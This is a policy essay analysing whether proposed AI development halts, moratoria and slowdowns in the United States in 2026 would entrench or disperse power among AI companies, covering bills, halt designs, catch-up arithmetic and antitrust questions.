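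The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or the future of humanity.
- Workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent job losses and spread the wealth of AI companies.
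- New data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the climate and the environment, and they create union jobs.
- New data centres get no government subsidy, and the communities affected can reject them.

The bill would also ban exports of chips for AI data centres, or for large-scale training and use of AI, to any country without comparable laws. The United States doesn't have such laws either, so at first the ban would probably cover nearly the whole world.

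The conditions for ending the moratorium have little to do with power in the sense that the sponsors' speeches suggest. The bill's findings quote Larry Ellison, founder of the software company Oracle, on a future of constant AI surveillance in which citizens "will be on their best behavior", but none of the conditions concerns who owns the data centres, how much market share a company may have, who may use the strongest models, or how a president or an army may use AI. Congress could meet them all and end the moratorium while a single company controlled the frontier.

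Some of the conditions would still spread power. Letting towns refuse data centres would give them leverage they lack today over very large companies. Sharing the wealth would leave the owners with less money to spend on politics, the route to power that worries Sanders most. The bill would also make the Secretary of Energy publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, including the financial vehicles involved in running it, which might reveal who is really behind some of the centres. The reports would cover water, noise and wages, but not who uses the computing power or what for.

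Approval of products before release is harder to judge. It would not cover a model that a chief executive keeps for his own use, and it would give the government a new power to decide which companies may sell their models. Ocasio-Cortez complained that the government, which would do the reviewing, had used AI against the public.

A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, because one Congress cannot bind the next, so the conditions are only a political promise. Lacalle sees the opposite danger. He calls the bill an open-ended ban that would last until Washington agreed on everything from labour policy to the meaning of safe AI, and doubts that this would happen soon. Both outcomes are possible, and in either case the date the moratorium ended would have little to do with whether anyone had become less likely to dominate.

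The bill is still a long way from becoming law. Mother Jones (2026) attributed its poor prospects largely to the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI and the industry's political spending. Heffernan (2026), in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a hostile column written after the midterms, counts 20 Democratic co-sponsors for the House version. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the next one, and it would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

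Most of the public support for stopping data centres has little to do with concentrated power. At the press conference in November, Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about energy costs, strain on the grid, pollution and health. According to Common Dreams, a Quinnipiac poll of 29 September found that 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans opposed new data centres in their communities. New York's governor has announced a one-year moratorium. Lacalle reports that Texas, under a Republican governor, stopped approving grid connections in August for data centres of 75 megawatts or more, and stopped issuing environmental permits in September.

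Leicht expects this coalition to decide the details. A pause could pass only with the votes of people who care about jobs, bills and the environment, and he thinks they would drop provisions that matter mainly to people worried about catastrophe. The result might be a pause without the export ban, for instance, or rules on selling AI but none on developing it inside companies. Provisions to prevent a coup also lack a large constituency, so they would presumably be dropped too. Conditions on electricity and jobs are the most likely to survive.

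### The second Sanders bill

A later bill fits the argument about dominance better. On 23 September Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in the House the next day. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any AI that could plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government. This would cover at least some of the AI that a person might use for a coup.

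Heffernan reports that the pause would forbid training, modifying or fine-tuning (adapting a finished model through further training) any AI system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Sixteen thousand H100 chips could perform that many operations in around a week, so the threshold would spare small developers. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules.

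In a press release reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said the bill would also immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. If regulators could enforce this, it would stop a process that might turn a small lead into a large one. The data-centre bill does not directly affect that process, because agents can keep improving methods on the chips a company already has.

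But the second bill is mainly meant to keep AI under human control. Casar warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", which covers both dangers. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes AI company employees who support the bill, and they talk about existential catastrophe. The rules that would end the pause are about safety, so a company could comply with all of them and still have a model that obeys its chief executive over the law.

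### What people would have to do with the time

Each route to dominance would need its own check. Auditors would need access to training data to guard against secret loyalties, and executives must not be able to choose which data they see. Somebody outside each company would have to know which unreleased models it has and who is using them. Armies would need AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, and independent testers to confirm that they do. Governments would need a common measure of how fast AI is speeding up each company's research.

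A halt does not produce any of this by itself. The United States has had more than three years since the 2023 letter to pass a law on frontier AI, but by September Congress had done little to rein in the industry, as the Los Angeles Times noted. It is fair to ask why another year would be different.

One answer is that a moratorium changes who benefits from delay. At present, if Congress does nothing, AI companies carry on as before. Under the data-centre bill, they could not build until Congress acted, which would give them a strong reason to want a law. The bill would also slow the industry's growth, giving regulators a better chance in the race that Callander describes. But the companies might find it cheaper to lobby for a weak law or for repeal, and the industry, with revenue in the tens of billions, can afford to try both.

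Scientists and governments have halted research before, and some of these halts produced rules. In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety precautions under which most of the work could resume, and the National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in June 1976. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had a new procedure for reviewing such research.

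In both cases people used the time much as the argument for a halt requires. But the rules dealt with laboratory accidents and dangerous pathogens, not with who would own the technology or profit from it, and the people writing them didn't have to take power away from anyone. Checks on AI companies and governments would have to do that, so they would probably meet much more resistance. Even without such resistance, the guidelines on DNA took almost two years and the new review procedure more than three, so the twelve months in the invented example look short.

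Carlsmith suggests that several independent bodies could share oversight of an international halt, with powers that expire unless renewed and a requirement to work transparently. These safeguards might keep the institutions running the halt from becoming a new concentration of power. People would still have to build the checks on companies and governments that the halt was meant to allow time for.

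### The break-even condition

Even if a halt reduces the risk of dominance, it may create other risks, for example by protecting incumbents or by giving an authority too much power. The case for a halt therefore depends on whether it removes more risk than it adds.

Suppose that without a halt there is a 10% chance that some company, group or state will gain unchecked power within ten years, and that a halt would remove 30% of this risk. The halt would then lower the risk by 3 percentage points (0.10 × 0.30). If it also added more than 3 points of risk, it would make unchecked power more likely. In general, if the risk is *p*, and a halt removes a share *r* of it but adds a risk of *a*, the halt reduces the overall risk only if *a* is smaller than *p* × *r*.

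These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Different guesses lead to very different limits on how much risk a halt may add:

| Ten-year risk without a halt | Halt removes 10% of it | Halt removes 30% of it | Halt removes 50% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10% | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
| 20% | 2 points | 6 points | 10 points |

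People who are very worried about dominance can therefore accept a riskier halt. Someone who expects the lead to keep changing hands every few weeks might put the risk of dominance at 5% or lower. For them, even a fairly effective halt would have to be almost harmless to be worthwhile.

The share of the risk that a halt removes depends on several premises at once. Suppose that 60% of the risk comes from models stronger than today's, that a halt has a 70% chance of stopping their development, and that there is a 70% chance people use the time well. The halt then removes about 29% of the risk (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7), close to the 30% in the example. If the chance that people use the time well is only 20%, the share drops to about 8%, and the halt reduces risk overall only if it adds less than one point of its own. Supporters who have thought a lot about enforcement but little about what happens during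 the halt are likely to overestimate its value.

Delay alone would reduce the risk by much less than 30%. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year. If the hypothetical agreement between the United States and China removed all the risk for twelve months and changed nothing else, about 9% would remain for the rest of the decade. The gain would be one percentage point, and part of that gain would be risk postponed rather than removed. To gain three points, the two countries would have to use the year to build checks that cut the yearly risk by a little under a quarter from then on, which the agreement does not require them to do.

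Carlsmith makes a similar calculation for the risk of losing control of AI. During a delay, people go on dying of causes that safe superintelligence might cure, and civilisation remains exposed to nuclear war and pandemics. He puts this background risk at about 0.75% a year for an individual and 0.1% a year for civilisation. On those figures, another year of delay is worth it if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be quite easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades, since researchers would solve the easiest problems first.

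The same reasoning probably applies to power. The early months of a halt might produce the most useful checks, such as laws that are already drafted, while its enforcer's powers would tend to grow the longer it lasted. A halt could therefore be worthwhile in its first year and harmful by its fifth, and anyone deciding whether to extend it should compare how much risk of concentrated power another year would remove with how much it would add.

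The condition counts all unchecked power as equally bad, whether a company, a president or an international authority holds it. People who think one of these would be much worse would need to weight the numbers accordingly. The condition also leaves out the risk of losing control of AI. Someone who thinks this risk is large could reasonably support a halt that adds 4 points of dominance and removes only 3, but they would be accepting somewhat more concentrated power for the sake of safety.

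## How the kind of halt decides who gains

How much a halt adds to the risk of concentrated power depends mostly on what it stops. In the invented example, Company B could end the year six months behind Company A or level with it, depending on what the negotiators mean by "frontier". A ban on new data centres, or on releasing models, would lead to different results.

Most current proposals use one of five designs, or a mix of them. To compare them, suppose that B has as many chips as A but is six months behind in its work, while C knows everything A knows but has a tenth of the chips. Real followers usually have both handicaps, but separating them makes it easier to see which one a design removes.

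| Kind of halt | Company A after twelve months | B's six-month gap | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze in place | Has the same model | Still six months | Has the same model |
| Common ceiling at A's level | Has the same model | Gone by month six | Is closer, but still behind |
| Ban on new data centres | Has a better model | Still about six months | Cannot build, so stays at a tenth of A's compute |
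| Slowdown to half speed | Has made six months of progress | Would now take twelve months to cover | Has more time to buy chips |
| Stop on release only | Has a much better model, which only insiders use | Still six months, but the public is twelve months behind A | Cannot earn money from a new model |

### Freezing the gap or closing it

Under a freeze in place, A still has the best model at the end of the year, and B still needs six months to reach it. The freeze applies only to models, so both A's and B's researchers can spend the year on better methods. Whichever has more researchers, agents and chips for experiments will probably learn more, and that is likely to be A.

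Under a common ceiling set at the level of A's best model, B keeps working at its normal pace, reaches the ceiling in month six and stays level with A for the rest of the year. This is the only one of the five designs that reliably closes B's gap. C gains more slowly because it has to make up for its lack of chips with better methods.

### How long a follower needs

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

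C starts with a tenth of the compute that A's model took. After eight months its chips can do the work of twice as many, so it has the equivalent of a fifth. It has two fifths after sixteen months and four fifths after twenty-four, and it can match A's model after about twenty-seven. If the compute needed halves every *h* months and the follower has a share *s* of the leader's compute, the follower needs *h* × log₂(1/*s*) months to catch up. For C that is 8 × log₂(10), or 26.6. A company with 1% of A's compute would need about 53 months.

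Carlsmith uses this calculation to show how soon a rogue project could catch up with countries that had paused. The same calculation applies to a company lawfully catching up under a ceiling.

Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate is faster, at about sixfold a year, or a halving every 4.6 months. That is close to the fast end of the older interval, so the two estimates are compatible.

| Compute needed for a fixed level halves every | Time to catch up with 10% of the leader's compute | Time to catch up with 1% |
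|---|---|---|
| 4.6 months (sixfold a year) | 15 months | 31 months |
| 5 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |

Even at the fastest rate, C does not reach the ceiling within the year. At the eight-month rate, it ends the year with the equivalent of 28% of the compute it needs. At that rate, a company must start with about 35% of A's compute to catch up in twelve months, or about 17% if efficiency improves sixfold a year. A short ceiling therefore helps large followers much more than small ones.

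C could also buy more chips. If it tripled its compute early in the halt, its wait would fall from twenty-seven months to just under fourteen. This is physically possible, since Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, though the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take twelve. A ceiling combined with a ban on new data centres would rule this out and roughly double C's wait.

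The formula may overstate how well followers would do. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause if fewer people work on capabilities and less compute is available for experiments. C also depends on methods that others discover, and A might stop publishing its own.

Efficiency gains seem to be smaller for developers with little compute, too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares newer methods with LSTMs, an older type of neural network. For models trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the newer methods together improved efficiency only about eightfold. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain could be about twentyfold, which is less than the improvement in hardware. C trains at far larger scales, so the effect on C may be slight, but it would matter for a university or a small start-up.

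The same paper finds that progress comes in jumps. At the compute levels of 2023, the move from LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. Without a comparable change during a halt, C might wait much longer than twenty-seven months. But Carlsmith points out that automated AI research could speed progress up.

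### Why a cap on compute lets models improve

The ceiling in the example is a level of capability, but many proposals limit training compute instead. Finke warns that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under such a cap. If the cap equals the size of A's last training run, then at the eight-month doubling rate, a run of that size twelve months later is as effective as one about 2.8 times larger was when the cap began. A and B both have better models by then, so the cap has only slowed progress.

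If the cap were lower, say a tenth the size of A's last run, C could do any new run that A could, although A could do ten such runs at once and learn from all of them. A would also keep the model it trained before the cap. By the same arithmetic, it would take about twenty-seven months before anyone could match that model under the cap.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with its threshold of 10²⁵ operations, could have this effect. A company that had already used 10²⁶ operations on a model could not improve it, but Heffernan does not list selling it among the forbidden activities. The company might therefore have a product that newcomers could not legally match for two years or more.

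A regulator could hold capability steady by lowering the cap as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests that a panel of experts do this regularly, using tests that show when a model reaches a given performance with less compute than before. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update the law's compute thresholds without full approval from Parliament. The speed of these revisions would decide who catches up. If the panel lowered the cap more slowly than methods improved, everyone would advance. If it lowered the cap faster, followers could never reach A's level, so the ceiling would act as a freeze that keeps A in the lead.

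OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another kind of ceiling in November 2026. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can monitor AI better. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* explains that perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and that a lower score is better. Because the limits would be the same for everyone, followers could keep advancing until they reached them.

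But perplexity mostly reflects pre-training. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step makes it much more capable without improving its perplexity score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi notes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed most of this progress. In the example, B would reach A's score by month six, but A might have spent those months on post-training and still be ahead.

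The choice of measure can also favour one company over another. Davidmanheim (2026), in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. This lowers their perplexity per token, so a careless comparison would put Anthropic much closer to the limit than OpenAI. Pachocki lists the difficulty of comparing companies as a weakness, so negotiators would presumably try to correct for it, but they would be arguing about a correction that would give one side months of progress.

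Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a simple version of this limit would be good, though less good than other proposals for slowing down. They warn that developers could game it, since somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so seem well within the limit. Companies already at the limit would have the strongest reason to try something like this.

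### A ban on new data centres

A ban on building doesn't restrict training, so A and B keep improving their models with the chips they have. B stays about six months behind, or somewhat longer in calendar time, because part of the field's progress normally comes from adding compute.

C is worse off than under a ceiling. Better methods help A as much as they help C, so C's chips can only ever do what A's could have done about twenty-seven months earlier. C might have escaped this lag by raising money and building its own data centres, but under the ban it has to rent from companies that already own them, and the rent will rise if demand keeps growing while supply does not. A quota on chip production, one of the tools Al Ramiah and colleagues list, would have a similar effect.

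The ban would also hold back the leaders, who have the largest plans to build. If A was about to double its compute and C had no plans to build, the ban would stop A from pulling further ahead of C.

### An agreed slowdown

If A and B both work at half speed, A makes six months' worth of progress during the year. The difference between their models stays the same, but B takes twelve months to reach A's starting level instead of six.

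This could matter for the military route to dominance, because slowing AI research does not slow weapons factories, so the leader has longer to exploit the same advantage. But a slowdown that limits automated research may prevent a much larger gap from opening. Which effect is bigger depends on how much automation would otherwise have sped up research.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but wants AI development to slow down. One of his proposals is a "speed limit" that would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days and has adopted a 14-day wait at Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

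The effect might be small. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the rule into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two.

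The effect also depends on who has to wait. If every developer must wait after every new model, the order of the companies probably stays the same. If the rule covers only models that advance the world frontier, A has to wait but B does not. On Gould and Bostock's figures, A would then lose around four months on the way to superintelligence, which is most of its lead over B.

A leader that slows down alone loses ground more directly. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. If A did this while B kept going, A's lead over B would shrink from six months to about four and a half. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has kept up its smaller experiments, and A would lose less of its lead if it did the same. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (WSOC-TV) reports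 that Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, so six weeks is a noticeable part of it. The leader avoids this loss if its rivals agree to slow down too.

### Stopping training and stopping release

A halt on training limits how strong the strongest model can be, while a halt on release limits who may use it. A halt on release alone may give a small group more power than it would have with no halt.

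Suppose a regulator bans new releases for twelve months but lets companies use new models internally. At the start, A's best model is public, so customers and A's own staff have access to the same model. By the end of the year, A's staff have a model twelve months ahead of anything the public can use. If automated research had sped A up threefold, the lead would equal thirty-six months of progress at the old pace. B's staff have a strong model too. Auditors, courts and opposition parties, which might have to check what A does, are still using last year's models.

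C also loses, because it was relying on a new model to attract customers, while A can keep operating on income from its existing products.

Technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks companies could end up in this position without any rule. Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that a public release slows down research because it takes a lot of work on safeguards, secure hosting and legal questions. A release may also bring a political backlash if the model replaces workers. A company racing towards superintelligence might therefore decide that its best model is more valuable in-house.

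There is some evidence against this. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. He was defending Anthropic's safety record, so he had reason to emphasize the loss. Even so, holding back a model evidently hurts a company while customers are its main source of income. Patel is worried about a later stage, when research speed is worth more than sales.

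The Straits Times reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one. The internal delay matters more for concentration of power, because it keeps the company's own staff from getting too far ahead of everyone else.

Patel would bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public had had access to it for at least 90 days. Some people think the best models are already too dangerous to release, but Patel replies that any such model is certainly too dangerous to use to build the next one. His rule leaves a gap in the protection against concentrated power because he would let public versions refuse to do advanced AI research. The public would then get the model without the ability that could turn a small lead into a large one.

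A halt on training tends to shrink the insiders' advantage, while a halt on release tends to increase it. A may have an unreleased model when a training halt begins, but once it cannot train a better one, it has little reason to withhold this one. Even if A does withhold it, others will catch up under a common limit.

### What equal models leave unequal

Even if the ceiling lasts long enough for C to match A's model, C will still have only a tenth of A's chips. If A had 30,000 agents at work, as Anthropic did in August, C could run about 3,000 of the same quality. A halt on training may even widen this gap for a while, because A can use its idle training chips to serve customers or run more agents.

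Revenue also continues during a halt. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81 billion, according to WSOC-TV, on top of its income from customers. A company in that position can keep buying chips and hiring C's best researchers.

But equal models would make it harder for A to earn so much. Customers who can get the same quality from B, C or an open-weight model have no reason to pay extra for A's. Neither kind of halt would change who owns the chips, but a long common ceiling would reduce A's profits by pushing down its prices. A freeze in place would protect those profits, because A would have the best product for as long as the freeze lasted.

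### Which clauses to look for

Proposals rarely name their design, and their titles can mislead, so it is worth reading the text for these points:

- What does it compare a new model with? "Stronger than the developer's own best model" means a freeze in place. "Stronger than any existing model", or a fixed number for everyone, means a ceiling.
- What does it measure? If it limits only the compute or the perplexity of pre-training, models will go on improving through post-training and better methods, and the halt is really a slowdown.
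- Is the limit below models that already exist? If so, the text should say whether their owners may keep selling, using and modifying them. Permission to do so gives incumbents a temporary monopoly at that level.
- Does it restrict construction, upgrades, chip production or chip sales? Any of these protects the companies that already own compute, and may cancel the benefit of a ceiling.
- Who has to wait? A waiting period for all developers keeps their order, while one that applies only to the newest frontier model costs the leader more than its followers.
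- Does it cover internal use? Words such as "release", "offer" and "place on the market" leave a company free to use its best model in private. Amodei's outline for a law would have companies assess risks before each new training run and before internal use as well as before a commercial release, according to UA.News. An assessment is a weaker duty than a stop, but it at least gives outsiders a chance to learn that the model exists.

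## Whether a freeze protects the leading companies

In 2026, the people who argued most prominently for a slowdown ran companies that would be incumbents when it began. Critics inferred that they wanted protection from competition. Whether a slowdown would protect them depends on what they asked for and whether their rivals would have to slow down too.

### The September proposal

In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for international coordination to pace automated AI research. Their companies' heads took up the idea in September. On September 12, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He noted that when Anthropic argues for regulation, critics accuse it of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself.

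*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) critically examines the essay and sets out its three proposals. Every frontier company would admit independent evaluators, AI companies in democratic countries would commit to common rules, and the United States would coordinate with China. Anthropic adopted the first proposal immediately, without waiting for anyone else.

Common rules would require rival companies to discuss how fast to develop AI, which competition law may forbid. Amodei wrote that the US government would not have to join these talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

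Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella also supports slowing down, but that the executives disagree on how to do it.

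### The antitrust exemption

An antitrust exemption lets competitors coordinate in ways that competition law would otherwise forbid. The idea had support in Congress before Amodei's essay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by 7 October the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. If that description is right, they were asking for much more than permission to discuss safety.

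Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, had already objected on 15 September. The Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying that companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption are "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep rivals out. He was giving a personal opinion and said that President Trump would set the policy, but Trump had also rejected the calls for regulation.

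Ferguson has a good point about allowing the leading companies to agree to slow down while regulation keeps others out. If only the leading companies slow down, smaller companies can catch up, much as newcomers enter a market when a cartel raises its prices. If regulation makes entry expensive but the leaders still compete, customers lose some choice, though the leaders have to keep improving their products. When the agreement and the regulation are combined, the leaders can ease off without losing customers to anyone.

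Other officials doubted that the companies need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis, reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, seems to agree, saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver.

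The officials' favourite precedent is a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, in which the antitrust agencies said that companies could share technical information about threats, such as the signs of an attack, without much legal risk. AI companies could probably share vulnerabilities and incident reports on the same basis. An agreement on training investment, release dates or the pace of development is much closer to an agreement to limit output. Any company may slow down by itself, but a joint slowdown is legally riskier, and official guidance would not stop private plaintiffs from suing over it.

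Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California, and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI made an illegal deal, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They argue that competitors are not allowed to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous, as CBS News reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation, or even for an exemption.

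To win, the plaintiffs will have to show there was an agreement, and four executives saying publicly that they like the same idea may not count as one. Unlike Ferguson, they complain that customers will get worse products, which could be true even if the slowdown helped smaller companies catch up.

A legally required halt largely avoids this problem, because a company that stops training on government orders has not made a deal with its rivals. The agreement between the United States and China in the invented example would therefore need no exemption for the halt itself, though the rivals might still want one if they had to meet to settle the details.

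### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's answer

On 30 November Amodei published his second essay and announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November. The company had gone public eleven days earlier. He now wanted Congress to write the rules. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes five principles for a law, including mandatory testing and a regulator that could block dangerous models. The law would also slow the use of AI to build its own successors and stop companies from crossing capability thresholds without adequate safeguards.

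Anthropic's CEO again rejected a full pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, who sponsors the House version of the bill to ban superintelligence, replied that slowing down was not enough and that the law should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

Tech Trenches is sceptical about the delay. Anthropic had already disclosed it as a risk to investors in its share prospectus of 26 October. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to continue. It kept releasing products in the meantime, including two new models ten days before the listing. The newsletter's author still believes that Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

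OpenAI answered within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety improves, but developers should prove their safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, they want many companies to succeed and want shared standards so that careful companies do not fall behind. But UA.News notes that they did not say what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the standards.

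If the standards in OpenAI's proposal are voluntary, a trailing company can ignore them and catch up. If governments enforce them, whoever sets the thresholds and decides which safeguards are sufficient can keep trailing companies out. So it is hard to say whom the proposal would favour without those details.

### The lock-in objection

David Bellamy told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market. Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, an open-source developer backed by the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

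Suppose company A has the leading model and company B a weaker one. A customer thinks A's model is worth $100 a month and B's is worth $80, and each costs $20 a month to run. B can cut its price to $20 before it loses money, which would leave the customer $60 better off. A can match that at any price up to $40, so it keeps the customer and earns up to $20 a month, the difference in what the two models are worth to the customer.

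A freeze in place preserves this difference without increasing it. Since early 2024 the median leading model has held its position for about seven weeks. With ten million such customers, a seven-week lead would be worth about $320 million to A, and a lead protected by a year-long freeze would be worth $2.4 billion. If A would have kept its lead all year anyway, the freeze only removes the risk of losing it. Companies would have a strong reason to finish a training run just before a freeze starts.

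Not all customers want the best model. Open models can already do many of the coding tasks that people used to pay Anthropic for, and the difference in quality matters little for those tasks. A freeze protects the leading companies more in markets where customers will pay extra for the most capable model than in those where last year's model is good enough.

Some rivals cannot survive by cutting prices. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, told NPR that companies that can no longer compete on quality must sell themselves to the incumbent or close. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, thinks that "a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" would lock in the laboratories that already have the most computing power, money and distribution. But a private agreement between the leaders would hold Cohere back only if a law extended it to everyone, or if the large companies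 used their control over something Cohere needs, such as rented computing power.

Frosst's co-founder Aidan Gomez and the AI search company Perplexity also accuse the leaders of seeking rules to protect themselves. These companies compete with the leaders and would gain most if only the leaders had to slow down, so their objections deserve the same suspicion as the leaders' proposals. Karpf, who has less to gain, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but that Amodei has consistently called for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. For instance, requiring other companies to adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does would cost them a good deal and Anthropic almost nothing.

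### What the leaders would lose

Defenders of a slowdown reply that leading companies also lose by stopping. OpenAI says its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

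I don't think this evidence applies to a collective halt. Both companies were describing the disadvantage of stopping while others continue. If everyone stops, no competitor overtakes them, so it mostly disappears. OpenAI wants shared standards largely to avoid that disadvantage.

A collective halt would still deprive the leaders of the growth their investors have paid for. Karpf mentions that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion before its listing, and such hopes depend on much better models. A long halt might therefore cost A's shareholders more than C's. But A can live on revenue from its existing customers, while C probably depends on investors who expect it to catch up. If C has nine months of cash when a twelve-month freeze begins, it may not survive the freeze.

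The rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of the second essay is very weak evidence of how investors expect a slowdown to affect the company, and even weaker evidence of how they expect a general halt to affect it. The Associated Press reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day. However, they joined a set of global stock indexes at the close of trading, which forced index funds to buy them, and investors could have read about the delay in October.

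### Exempting small developers

Rules can also spare companies that are far behind. Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asks for fewer hurdles for small companies that do not work at the frontier. Fewer hurdles matter to small companies because much of the cost of regulation is fixed. If tests, audits and paperwork cost $50 million a year, they would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in August, but 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million.

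An exemption helps small developers, but the companies that threaten to overtake the leaders, such as B or the Institute of Foundation Models, are too close to the frontier to qualify for an exemption that still keeps dangerous models under control. Exempting C might eventually produce another competitor, but C would lose the exemption just as it became able to challenge the leaders.

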